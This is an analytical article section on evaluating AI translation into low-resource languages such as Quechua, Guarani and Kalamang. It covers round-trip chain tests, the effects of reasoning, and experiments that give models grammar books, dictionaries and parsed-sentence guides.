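The low-resource average combines two chains with very different results, one African and one South American. Gemini 3 Flash passed nearly twice as many texts in the African chain as in the South American one. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning passed 60.0% of texts in the African chain and 4.0% in the South American one.

Failures on the South American chain were also severe. Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 34 points per text, equivalent to one critical error and almost two major ones. Two of the chain's four languages, Portuguese and Spanish, have plenty of text, so the losses almost certainly come from Quechua, Guarani or both. The test can't show which, because the judge scores only the English at the end.

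Burkert and colleagues sent each text through one language at a time, so each score reflects a single language. On their 0-to-1 scale, 0.5 means that the core of the meaning came back but something substantial was lost or changed. Gemini 3 Flash, this time with reasoning, scored 0.90 in Spanish, 0.89 in Portuguese, 0.52 in Quechua and 0.50 in Guarani. The two low-resource languages, Quechua and Guarani, are therefore about equally hard for it.

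The test did not include Swahili, Hausa or Amharic, but it did include Tigrinya, which is related to Amharic and uses the same script. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.77 on Tigrinya, even though Tigrinya has about the same share of the web as Quechua and Guarani, at 0.001% each. The web count probably misses some Tigrinya pages, because language-identification software is worse at recognising text outside the Latin alphabet. Even so, the gap between the Tigrinya score and the Quechua and Guarani scores suggests that "low-resource" covers both languages a model can translate fairly well and languages it can barely translate.

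Newer and larger models do better. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.64 in Quechua and 0.74 in Guarani, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.63 and 0.70. The averages across all the models Burkert and colleagues tested were 0.30 and 0.31, compared with 0.88 in German. Nobody has published results for GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 on the eight chains, but the South American figures would probably be above 40% with these models.

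### What the pass rate implies about a single translation

A 40% pass rate sounds as if the model translates Quechua badly most of the time. But the text went through five translations, and a modest failure rate at each step adds up. Suppose that a text passes only if all five translations succeed, and that each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened at the others. Then

pass rate for the chain = *p*⁵, so *p* = (pass rate)^(1/5)

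| Result | Pass rate for the chain | Implied success per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high-resource average | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Africa | 78.5% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, South America | 40.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B without reasoning, South America | 4.0% | 52.5% |

By this calculation, Gemini gets about five out of six steps right in the South American chain. A single translation from English into Guarani would therefore be much less likely to fail than the 60% failure rate suggests.

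Models often fail when writing Quechua or Guarani but almost never when translating English into Portuguese. If the steps into Quechua and Guarani caused all the failures, each would succeed only about 63% of the time, since 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40.

The steps are also probably not independent, because some texts are harder to translate than others. A joke full of slang, for example, may go wrong in every language. In the extreme case, 40% of texts are translated correctly at every step and the other 60% fail at every step. The chain's pass rate is still 40%, but the success rate for a single translation is also 40%, rather than the 83% that independence would imply.

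The scoring rule can distort the result in the other direction. A translation with one major error scores 95 and passes. If each of the five steps adds one such error, the final text scores 75 and fails, even though each translation would pass on its own. So a 40% pass rate for the chain is compatible with a pass rate anywhere from 40% to 100% for single translations, or below 40% if later steps repair earlier mistakes.

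### Reasoning in the low-resource chains

Skorobogat and colleagues ran seven models both with and without reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage of texts that passed with reasoning, then without.

| Model | Africa | South America | Low-resource average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.0 / 27.5 | 15.0 / 9.0 | 28.0 / 18.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 51.5 / 60.0 | 3.0 / 4.0 | 27.2 / 32.0 |
| GLM-5 | 30.5 / 2.0 | 7.0 / 0.0 | 18.8 / 1.0 |
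| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 8.5 / 1.5 | 6.0 / 0.5 | 7.2 / 1.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.0 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 2.8 / 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.0 / 1.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 2.8 / 1.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |

Six of the seven models passed more texts with reasoning. The gain matters in practice for GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B, but DeepSeek still failed about 93% of texts with reasoning on. The comparisons for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B are weaker than the rest. Kimi-K2's reasoning version came out later than its non-reasoning version, and Alibaba trained the two versions of Qwen3-235B separately, so the differences may have causes other than the reasoning trace.

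The researchers suggest that reasoning may prevent some of the worst errors in unfamiliar languages. This fits the scores before the pass mark is applied, where GLM-5 averaged 26.5 points with reasoning in the low-resource chains and −9.2 without it. A negative score means penalties of more than 100 points, so reasoning seems to have improved many disastrous translations, though they were still bad.

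The paper also concludes that reasoning helps mainly in low-resource languages, but its figures give this little support. Averaged over the seven models, reasoning added 4.8 percentage points in the low-resource chains, 11.1 in the medium-resource chains and 6.4 in the high-resource ones. The low-resource gain may look small because several models were too weak to pass many texts with or without reasoning.

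The single-language tests support the claim better, at least for one model. In Burkert and colleagues' results, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.5's average score by about 0.11 in the ten languages with the least text, and by only 0.03 in the nine with the most. Its Quechua score rose from 0.38 to 0.64 and its Guarani score from 0.53 to 0.74, while its German score stayed at 0.91. A reasoning trace seems able to help with a language that a strong model has partly learned.

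As with the team's overall results, though, some of that gain may have come from better translation back into English, which would not help a user who needs a leaflet in Quechua.

Gemini 3 Flash, which scored highest on the chains, is missing from the table because the Tübingen team ran it only without reasoning. Its result shows that a model can do well in these languages without reasoning, but not whether reasoning would have helped it. In tests by Burkert and colleagues, it averaged 0.75 across all 29 languages at its default reasoning setting and 0.73 at the minimal one.

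### Which texts survive

The results by type of text are averages over all eight chains, so they don't show which types are hardest in low-resource languages.

| Type of text | Texts | All 22 configurations | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core meaning and logic | 24 | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| Speaker's intention | 26 | 60.2 | 88.5 |
| Links between sentences | 21 | 59.0 | 89.3 |
| Politeness and formality | 28 | 56.4 | 89.7 |
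| Implied content | 21 | 54.0 | 86.9 |
| Humanities abstracts | 20 | 49.8 | 90.0 |
| Science and engineering abstracts | 20 | 48.8 | 85.6 |
| Informal text | 40 | 30.8 | 80.3 |

Informal text is clearly the hardest, even for Gemini. The poor result for scientific abstracts is less certain because it depends on how the judge scores them. When the researchers used the judge's overall score from 0 to 100 instead of counting errors, scientific abstracts were the easiest type, averaging 71.3, and informal text was still the hardest, at 63.3. Abstracts are dense, so a model has more chances to make mistakes, and the error count adds these up. An abstract with five wrong terms fails, although a reader might still find it mostly accurate.

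Models also did badly on implied content in the single-language tests, where it was the hardest of seven categories. One example from Burkert and colleagues calls a man more of a Walter Mitty than a Casanova, which means nothing if either allusion is lost. They also tested 133 new English items to find what strong models still get wrong. Numbers, counterfactuals and idioms mostly came back intact. The models had more trouble keeping track of who did what when a passage contained two people of the same gender. They kept the events, but could turn "she dismissed his concerns" into "the concerns were dismissed".

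Idioms did much worse in the chains than in the single-language test. In a separate set of 60 difficult sentences, Skorobogat and colleagues found that 35.3% of those with idioms and cultural metaphors passed, the lowest rate of five categories. Gemini 3 Flash passed 65.6%. Idioms probably did worse in the chains because each one went through four languages instead of one, many of the models were weaker, and the judges in the single-language test gave full marks to a plain paraphrase such as "raining heavily" for "raining cats and dogs".

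### Does reasoning hurt informal text?

The results reported by Skorobogat and colleagues don't support their claim that reasoning consistently hurts the translation of informal text. The table gives pass rates with reasoning, then without, averaged over all eight chains.

| Model | Informal text | Change | Change for all types of text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2 | 47.2 / 32.1 | +15.1 | +15.0 |
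| GLM-5 | 45.9 / 33.1 | +12.8 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 15.9 / 12.8 | +3.1 | +13.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.9 / 56.9 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.0 / 46.9 | −1.9 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.8 / 25.3 | −2.5 | +11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 27.8 / 36.6 | −8.8 | −0.2 |

With reasoning, four of the seven models did worse on informal text and three did better. Three of the four losses are smaller than the standard error of a single score, about three points, so only DeepSeek's is large enough to take seriously. The gains for Kimi-K2 and GLM-5 also exceed the standard error. On the judge's overall 0-to-100 score, only three models did worse with reasoning.

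Reasoning helped less with informal text than with other kinds. It added 2.4 points on average, compared with 8.9 across all types of text and 12.8 for scientific abstracts. The researchers suggest that reasoning models overcomplicate simple colloquial sentences and end up in the wrong register. That could explain the smaller gain, but nobody has tested it by examining the models' reasoning traces.

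### When a bad translation comes back looking good

The main weakness of round-trip tests is that two errors can cancel out. Suppose a model translates "river" into the wrong Guarani word, then translates that word back as "river". The final English is correct, but the translation would mislead a Guarani speaker. Literal translation can hide errors in the same way. An English idiom translated word for word may be nonsense in Amharic, but a word-for-word translation back restores it exactly.

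A round trip can also make a good translation look bad, because the model may make mistakes when translating it back. Harold Somers raised both problems in 2005. Later work was more favourable to round-trip testing. Burkert and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Aiken and Park in which round-trip quality correlated with human ratings of the one-way translations.

A model may also write in the wrong language. If it produces Spanish when the prompt asks for Guarani, translating back into English becomes easier, and a judge who sees only the English can't detect the error. The Romansh and Tatar outputs showed that this is a real risk in low-resource languages. It may also explain an odd result in the chains. Nemotron-3-Nano, the weakest model in the test, passed none of the 200 texts in the Near Eastern chain but nine in the South American one, more than Gemma 4 31B did with or without reasoning.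 Such a weak model seems unlikely to handle Quechua and Guarani better than Greek and Turkish. It may have stayed in Spanish or Portuguese, but only a check of the intermediate texts could show whether it did.

Model judges compare two English texts fairly well. Burkert and colleagues asked three professional linguists to score 300 round trips and compared their average scores with those of three model judges. The correlation was 0.78, both overall and for low-resource languages, and the linguists agreed with one another slightly less closely than that. Like the judges, however, the linguists saw only the English, so this result doesn't show that the translations in between were good.

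Skorobogat and colleagues tried three scoring methods in Lost in Translation, and scores fell in low-resource languages under all three, but Grok was the only judge. The second-place model in the low-resource chains also depends on the scoring method. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning is second by pass rate, while Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning is second by average points.

### The researchers' reply

As part of its answer to these objections, the team chose 60 sentences that ought to cause trouble for round trips, 12 in each of five groups: idioms, words with several meanings, shifts of register, confusing syntax, and physical words used for abstract ideas. The team sent these through the same eight chains. If such sentences made round trips unreliable, the ranking of the models should have changed. The ranking hardly changed, and its correlation with the ranking on the main test was 0.95.

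They also read some of the outputs and found that when an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, the stronger models usually kept the fault because they had been prompted to translate faithfully. It was then still visible in the final English, where the judge could penalise it.

This addresses the worry that later steps hide earlier mistakes by repairing them, but does little about the worry that errors cancel. A model that translates an English idiom literally at each step will tend to return the original idiom at the end. The stable ranking doesn't help either, because both sets of sentences went through the same kind of round trip and share any flaw in the method. A stronger test would be to have speakers of Quechua, Guarani, Hausa and Amharic rate a sample of the intermediate texts, then compare their ratings with the judge's.

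### The correlation with user ratings

The researchers also argue that round-trip scores match what users prefer. They compared the scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found a rank correlation of 0.94.

That figure comes from only six model variants: Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each with and without reasoning. The formula for a rank correlation is

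ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. With six models and no ties, swapping two neighbours makes Σ*d*² equal to 2, which gives 0.94. So the two rankings were the same except for one pair of neighbours. A match that close would happen by chance only about 6 times in 720, but one more swap would have lowered the correlation to 0.89.

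The comparison also used single round trips instead of chains, and LMArena users vote on all sorts of answers, not only translations. The seven languages were Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. All of them have plenty of text, so the correlation can't show whether a translation that passes in Hausa or Guarani would satisfy speakers of those languages.

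## Experiments that give the model a grammar book, a dictionary or examples

A model depends on the prompt to translate a language it has barely seen in training, so researchers can use such languages to test directly whether supplying the words and grammar is enough for an accurate translation. So far the words have helped much more than the grammar, unless someone works out in advance how the grammar applies to each sentence.

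### One book about Kalamang

The best-known test of this kind is Machine Translation from One Book, which Garrett Tanzer and colleagues released in 2023. It uses Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web, according to *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024). Kalamang suits the test because the linguist Eline Visser had documented it thoroughly. Tanzer's team supplied Visser's 500-page grammar book, a word list and about 400 parallel sentences. The model gets some or all of this material in its prompt and translates 100 short sentences, 50 in each direction.

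Besides explanations, the grammar book has more than 1,000 examples in what linguists call glossed text. Each is a parallel sentence with a word-by-word analysis. One, about a dog eating a fish, begins *bal se sor=at na*. A second line translates *bal* as "dog", *sor* as "fish" and *na* as "consume", and labels *=at* as an object marker. A third line gives the whole sentence in English.

The models of 2023 couldn't process the whole book at once, so the researchers gave them selected parts. The models' best score for translation into Kalamang was 45.8 on chrF, a version of chrF++ that compares only characters. A person who didn't know Kalamang but had the same materials scored 57.0. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process a million tokens at once, was given the entire book and scored 59.1.

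*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores and the results of repeating the test with GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. Its results appear to be the newest full results for a large model.

| Material in the prompt | chrF into Kalamang |
| --- | --- |
| None | 17.4 |
| Grammar | 44.7 |
| Parallel sentences | 56.7 |
| Grammar and parallel sentences | 58.2 |

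Each of the last two scores has a standard deviation of about three points, so chance could explain both the 1.5 points gained by adding the grammar to the sentences and Gemini 1.5 Pro's two-point lead over the human learner.

The human score is also an unreliable standard. Aycock, Stap and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) that the learner may have picked up some Kalamang from the test sentences while working through them. For human ratings, Google's team asked the same learner to rate both the models' translations and the learner's own. Petty, Goe and Linzen write in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) that the models in both early studies fell short of the human. That doesn't match the chrF scores for translation into Kalamang, though it may be true of translation from Kalamang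 or of the human ratings.

The book is also too long for smaller models to read in full. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) counted 484,000 tokens in it, far more than their 8-billion-parameter Llama model could read. They instead trained a compact memory of the whole book that the model could load. With this memory, translations into English scored 11.0 chrF points higher than when the model read only the first 130,000 tokens. But the model did no better with the memory than with a curated selection from the book, which suggests that most of the useful material is in a fairly small part of the book.

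### Separating the examples from the explanations

Aycock and colleagues tested which part of Visser's book helps translation. They separated its explanations from its examples, counting short word pairs as examples. The examples make up less than a fifth of the text. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash one part or the other and scored the translations with chrF++.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
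| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Glossed sentences only, tidied up | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five closest examples for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, they produced 85% of the book's gain, and the tidied version produced 97%. Five examples chosen for each word of the sentence came to less than 1% of the book's length, but scored 4.5 points higher than the whole book for translation into Kalamang (last row).

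The explanations helped a model that was given nothing else, but the improvement may have little to do with grammar. The explanations contain many Kalamang words, and scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, so a model could gain ten points by learning those words without using the rules.

That analysis can't rule out a small benefit from the rules. When the prompt also included the word list and 400 extra sentences, translations into Kalamang scored 43.7 with the whole book and 40.7 with just the book's parallel sentences, without glosses. The team also used Flash to save money, and the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro might have benefited more from the explanations.

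The same experiment in Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini had probably seen a little in training, gave the book even less credit.

| Material in the prompt | Into Nepali | From Nepali | Into Guarani | From Guarani |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.5 | 65.2 | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Whole book | 42.6 | 64.4 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Examples only | 42.5 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Explanations only | 41.8 | 64.5 | 19.3 | 34.5 |

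In Nepali, nothing made much difference. In Guarani, translations were worse with the whole book than with no book, and the explanations lowered scores by about seven points in each direction. One possible reason is that a long prompt makes the few useful lines hard to find among thousands of irrelevant ones. Shaw and colleagues cite a similar result from Hus and Anastasopoulos, who tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages in 2024. In 13 of them, the model did better with only the dictionary and parallel sentences than with the full grammar book.

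Researchers can also train a model on parallel sentences instead of putting them in its prompt. Aycock and colleagues trained NLLB on the sentences from the Kalamang book, which took an hour on one graphics processor. The trained model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 when translating into English.

### Longer sentences in Kanuri

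A grammar might be more useful when the sentences to translate are unlike its examples. Shaw and colleagues tested this in Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak in and around northeast Nigeria. They had a dictionary and a 373-page grammar, from which they extracted 2,001 parallel sentences. One set of test sentences used general vocabulary, and the other used terms from health and humanitarian work, which the grammar covers less well.

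GPT-4.1 translated each set twice, once with the full grammar and once with only the grammar's parallel sentences. The model had the dictionary or glossary terms both times. A linguist who knew almost no Kanuri translated the general sentences with the same grammar and dictionary. Kanuri speakers then compared each translation with one by a native speaker and chose the more natural one. To judge accuracy, Kanuri speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original.

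| Sentences | Translator and material | chrF | Naturalness | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | GPT-4.1, full grammar | 17.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| General | GPT-4.1, parallel sentences | 19.2 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| General | Linguist, full grammar | 19.3 | 11.5 | 26.9 |
| Humanitarian | GPT-4.1, full grammar | 23.4 | 6.9 | 35.3 |
| Humanitarian | GPT-4.1, parallel sentences | 24.3 | 8.8 | 35.3 |

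On the last two scales, 100 means judges chose the translation as often as the native speaker's. So an accuracy of 35.3 means the judge preferred GPT-4.1's version in about 18% of pairs.

The full grammar didn't help with the humanitarian sentences either. Most of the differences between the two prompts are within the margin of error, but the prompt with the grammar never scored higher. Accuracy was higher than naturalness in every row, as expected of a translator who has the words but doesn't know how people combine them.

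Some errors changed the meaning of the text. One sentence advised keeping away from anyone shouting in public. Translated back into English, GPT-4.1's Kanuri version read, "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

GPT-4.1 scored 58.2 in Kalamang and no more than 24.3 on these Kanuri sentences. Part of the reason is that the Kalamang sentences are short and simple, while a typical Kanuri one is an instruction to put on gloves and safety glasses before using a long grass cutter. The model scored higher, at 32.6, on simple sentences from a Kanuri handbook, but this was still far below its Kalamang score. A high score on the Kalamang test is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would translate a health leaflet, even with a good grammar and dictionary.

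The linguist's result comes from one person and 102 sentences, but if a trained reader of grammars can't do better than the model with the same books, the books may not contain enough information to write good Kanuri.

### Tasks where grammar did help

Aycock and colleagues also tried two tasks that depend more directly on grammar. In one, the model had to pick the original Kalamang sentence over a version with its words out of order. In the other, it had to gloss a sentence by labelling each part of each word.

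The book's explanations didn't help with these tasks either. Gemini labelled 21.0% of word parts correctly with the explanations alone, 45.4% with the examples alone and 40.1% with the whole book. A much shorter description of the grammar did help. The researchers took facts about Kalamang from Grambank, a database that records features such as word order and noun cases in a standard form, and turned them into a prompt with short explanations. Adding this prompt to the examples raised the model's score at spotting the original sentence by up to three percentage points.

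In the glossing task, the same combination scored 46.1%, slightly above the best of five systems trained for the task. That is only 0.7 points more than the examples alone scored, a difference of a few word parts in a test of 447 words. The summary gave no consistent benefit in translation. This fits the distinction between analysing a form and writing a translation. Knowing that objects come before verbs helps a model spot a scrambled sentence, but translation also requires vocabulary, such as the word for "fish".

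### Invented languages with complete rules

The models in these experiments might have been unable to use a written grammar, or the grammars might have been too vague and incomplete to use. Liu and colleagues found evidence that models could at least follow a simple rule. GPT-4 Turbo predicted the output of a linear function correctly 30% of the time from examples and 96% when the prompt stated the formula. But most of the models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, made poor use of a word list and a short grammar sketch for Kalamang.

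Petty and colleagues removed the vagueness by inventing languages. Each of their grammars consists of paired rules that build a sentence in two languages at once. In their example with English and Japanese, one rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese, and others pair up the words, so that "I open the box" becomes *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. In the experiments, every word was made up, so the models could not have seen it before. The prompt contained the full set of rules and one sentence to translate, with no sample translations. Most sentences had only one correct translation, and the researchers counted an answer as right only if it matched exactly.

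GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, was almost perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. So a recent model can translate from rules alone, an ability Aycock's team found no evidence of in 2024. But accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from a few dozen rules towards the several thousand a real language would need, and it also fell on sentences longer than about 20 words.

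Reordering the words caused almost no trouble, even when the target language put the object first and the subject last, an order found in less than 1% of the world's languages. Verb endings that agree with the subject were harder, especially when only the target language had them. The writing system also made a large difference. GPT-5 did best in the Latin alphabet, worse in Cyrillic and worse still in Hebrew. When the Hebrew words had vowel marks, it got nothing right, even though the prompt contained the exact words.

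Most of GPT-5's mistakes involved vocabulary. It chose the wrong word from the target language, left a source word untranslated or omitted a word. These grammars include the dictionary, so a large grammar also includes a long word list. Finding the right entry seems to have been harder than applying the rules of syntax.

Real translation is harder than this test in most respects, because the invented languages have a direct counterpart for every word, no ambiguity and no idioms. Petty and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit on one part of the task. A descriptive grammar like Visser's also leaves out some rules, because its author writes for linguists who can fill the gaps.

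### Analysing each sentence for the model

Because a model may struggle to find and apply the right rule in a grammar book, researchers have tried doing that work first and putting the result in the prompt. They have tested this in several languages, and results improved as they supplied more of the analysis.

In a 2025 study of Manchu by Renhao Pei and four colleagues, dictionary entries improved the translations, but grammatical information didn't. Asking the model to reason step by step made the translations worse, as Pei and colleagues explain in later work. The model had to work out for itself how the rules applied, and the extra steps gave it more chances to make mistakes.

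Work on Coptic, the last stage of the Egyptian language, was more encouraging. In *Syntax as a Rosetta Stone*, Purushothama, Thronson and colleagues (2026) analysed each sentence with a parser, a program that identifies how the words relate, such as which noun is the object of which verb. They gave the model the parser's output, a description of that output in plain English, or advice on translating the sentence's difficult constructions. This information helped less than dictionary entries did, but combining the two gave significant gains in models of different sizes and the best results yet for Coptic into English.

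Pei and colleagues went furthest, with Xibe and with Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000 speakers. They started from sentences that linguists had already parsed and wrote 77 grammar rules for Xibe and 82 for Chintang. A program then turned each parsed sentence into a guide for translating it, in four stages:

1. It listed the dictionary entries for every word.
2. It described each word's form and inserted any grammar rule that applied.
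3. It joined the words into phrases, starting with the smallest, and explained how each part related to the rest.
4. It left blanks for the meanings, which the model had to fill in before translating the whole sentence.

For comparison, the same model translated each sentence with the same dictionary entries and rules in a plain list, and with an instruction to work step by step. A model judge scored the English translations from 0 to 100, and the table shows the average scores. A score of 33 means the translation has serious errors, and 66 means it conveys the main meaning with minor errors.

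| Model | Xibe, list | Xibe, guide | Chintang, list | Chintang, guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.7 | 63.3 | 43.2 | 65.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 40.0 | 45.4 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 42.9 | 39.5 | 31.8 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6 | 48.7 | 32.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 28.6 | 41.8 | 25.1 | 48.6 |

The guide helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by a lot. The plain list was unhelpful in Chintang, where a simple program that replaced each word with its first dictionary meaning scored 35.2, better than five of the six models did with the list.

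The gains were larger in Chintang than in Xibe, but they may not be entirely due to grammar. The Chintang guides seem to give each word's meaning in context, because the linguists' annotations already included it, while the plain prompt lists every possible meaning. In Xibe, the model had to choose the meaning itself in both conditions, so the Xibe results are probably a better measure of what the grammatical guidance adds.

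Even with a guide, the models filled in some blanks incorrectly. Gemma 4 31B, the best of them, got every phrase right in 69 of 151 Xibe sentences. Translations of those sentences averaged 74.4, compared with 54.0 for sentences with at least one wrong phrase. Chintang showed almost the same pattern. Harder sentences probably lead to both more wrong phrases and worse translations, so the wrong phrases may not explain the whole gap of about 20 points.

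### Training models to do the analysis themselves

The guides depend on parsed sentences, which most low-resource languages don't have. So Pei and colleagues filled in the blanks in the guides and trained smaller models on the completed guides to produce the analysis on their own. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, on the same 100-point scale.

| Method | Xibe | Chintang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training, rules in a list | 36.0 | 24.4 |
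| No training, guide in the prompt | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning on translations only | 31.4 | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuning on translations and completed guides | 35.7 | 26.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 25.6 |

Neither kind of training worked nearly as well as putting the guide in the prompt. The models soon learned to write analyses with the headings and terms a linguist would use, but the content was often wrong, as with the Xibe bell robbed "at the ear". Reinforcement learning didn't fix this, perhaps because the reward depended on the translated phrases and not on whether the model had parsed the sentence correctly. The model also made only a few attempts per sentence, so it may have rarely produced a correct analysis to reinforce.

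Drafting and then revising helped a little in Arabic and Farsi, but that method starts from a translation that is already roughly right. In Xibe and Chintang, the models often couldn't work out who did what to whom, and practice at writing out the steps didn't give them the missing knowledge.

### Rewarding a model for using the material

A second study from June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026), had more success with reinforcement learning by setting a different goal. It aimed to make a model better at using whatever material it receives, so that the skill would carry over to new languages.

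They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 23,600 sentence pairs from four varieties of Romansh and seven other small languages. For each sentence, the prompt included two dictionary entries per word, a few similar sentences with translations and, where available, two passages from a grammar book. The model wrote several answers, and the reward for each was its chrF score. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same model to reproduce the reference translations from the same prompts.

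Translations into the last five languages listed below were from English, and translations from Romansh were into German. Scores are chrF, which ranges from 0 to 100.

| Language | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romansh, varieties used in training | 34.1 | 60.2 | 51.6 |
| Romansh, other varieties | 32.0 | 54.6 | 47.9 |
| Kalamang | 25.6 | 28.6 | 34.6 |
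| Dinka | 16.1 | 5.1 | 22.9 |
| Wolof | 15.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 |
| Guarani | 17.3 | 6.4 | 26.8 |
| Kachin | 17.7 | 1.3 | 27.2 |

Fine-tuning was better for Romansh, including the two varieties left out of this training, while reinforcement learning was better for all five unrelated languages. Šnajdr and colleagues call these five languages unseen because they were not in this training, but the underlying model's earlier training may well have included some Guarani or Wolof.

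The team also tested the model without the material to check whether it had been using it. The reinforcement-learned model's average for the five languages fell from 26.8 to 11.9, slightly below the 13.4 it scored without material before reinforcement learning. So the training had not taught it these languages. A model from the Llama family showed the same advantage for reinforcement learning when the material was in the prompt.

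The size of that advantage is less certain. The reinforcement-learning model was trained to raise its chrF score and then tested on chrF, so some of its lead may come from learning what raises the score. The fine-tuned model's scores also look too low for ordinary bad translations. In Kachin it scored 1.3 with the dictionary, sentences and grammar, and 18.3 without them. Text in the right alphabet usually shares enough short character sequences with the reference to score above 1.3, so the model may often have answered in the wrong language or not at all. Nobody who speaks these languages checked the output.

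The scores after reinforcement learning are still low. This small model scored 34.6 in Kalamang, well below the 58.2 that GPT-4.1 had reached a year earlier without any special training.

### Which material the model used

Šnajdr and colleagues then repeated the training several times, each time leaving out one kind of material from both the training and the test. The table gives the chrF scores for Kalamang.

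| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Without grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Without parallel sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| Without dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

The researchers rank the dictionary as the most useful resource, which is right for Romansh and for translation into Kalamang. For translation from Kalamang into English, removing the parallel sentences hurt slightly more than removing the dictionary. Grammar mattered least in every case, as it had in Manchu and in Aycock's tests.

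In this experiment, though, a program chose the grammar passages by looking for strings of characters they shared with the sentence. This works well for finding a dictionary entry but badly for finding a rule, since a passage on how to mark objects may not contain any word from the sentence. In the Xibe and Chintang guides, rules were chosen to match the parsed sentence, and grammar made a clear difference. Studies may disagree over whether models can use grammar largely because only some of them gave the model the right rule and explained where it applies.

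### Washing and feeling cold

To illustrate these differences, the table shows how the four versions of the Qwen model translated one Kalamang sentence from the tests. The reference translation is "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold."

| Training | Without the material | With the material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Rustam and Waruotkin are the ones who are eating the food. | Rustam wants to wash his hands. |
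| Reinforcement learning | Rustam sees and hears the sound. | Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold. |

Without a dictionary or examples, both models recognised the name Rustam and made up the rest.

With the material, the fine-tuned model's translation included washing but added hands, which the reference doesn't mention, and left out the second half of the sentence, about the cold. A reader would think that Rustam wants to wash his hands and would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Such an error could matter in a patient's description of symptoms, though it hardly matters in a story.

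The reinforcement-learning model's translation kept both ideas and most of the structure. "Wash" is a reasonable choice for "bathe" here, and most readers would understand the situation. But the translation uses "and" instead of "but", so it just lists two facts about Rustam, while the original implies that the cold put him off bathing. It also changes the past tense to the present.

The researchers' other example involves a family relationship. The reference translation is "Granny Ruslan's grandmother is still strong". The reinforcement-learning model matched it exactly, but the fine-tuned model wrote "Granny Ruslan is still strong", which is about the wrong woman. The researchers chose both examples to illustrate their method, so the examples can't show how often either model makes such mistakes.

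### What solving a grammar puzzle shows

The International Linguistics Olympiad is a competition for secondary-school students. A typical problem gives some sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and contestants work out the rules and translate new sentences. Such a problem resembles a small version of the Kalamang test.

For *LOBSTER*, Lian, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 96 linguistics olympiad problems from 2003 to 2024, covering more than 90 languages. Half of a model's score came from its answers and half from its explanation of the rules, which a judge model checked against a list of rules from the official solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, just ahead of GPT-5 and well ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini. Gemini averaged 0.55 out of 1 on Indo-European languages but only 0.25 on South American ones and 0.29 on Papuan ones. All three models now have stronger successors,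 which would probably score higher.

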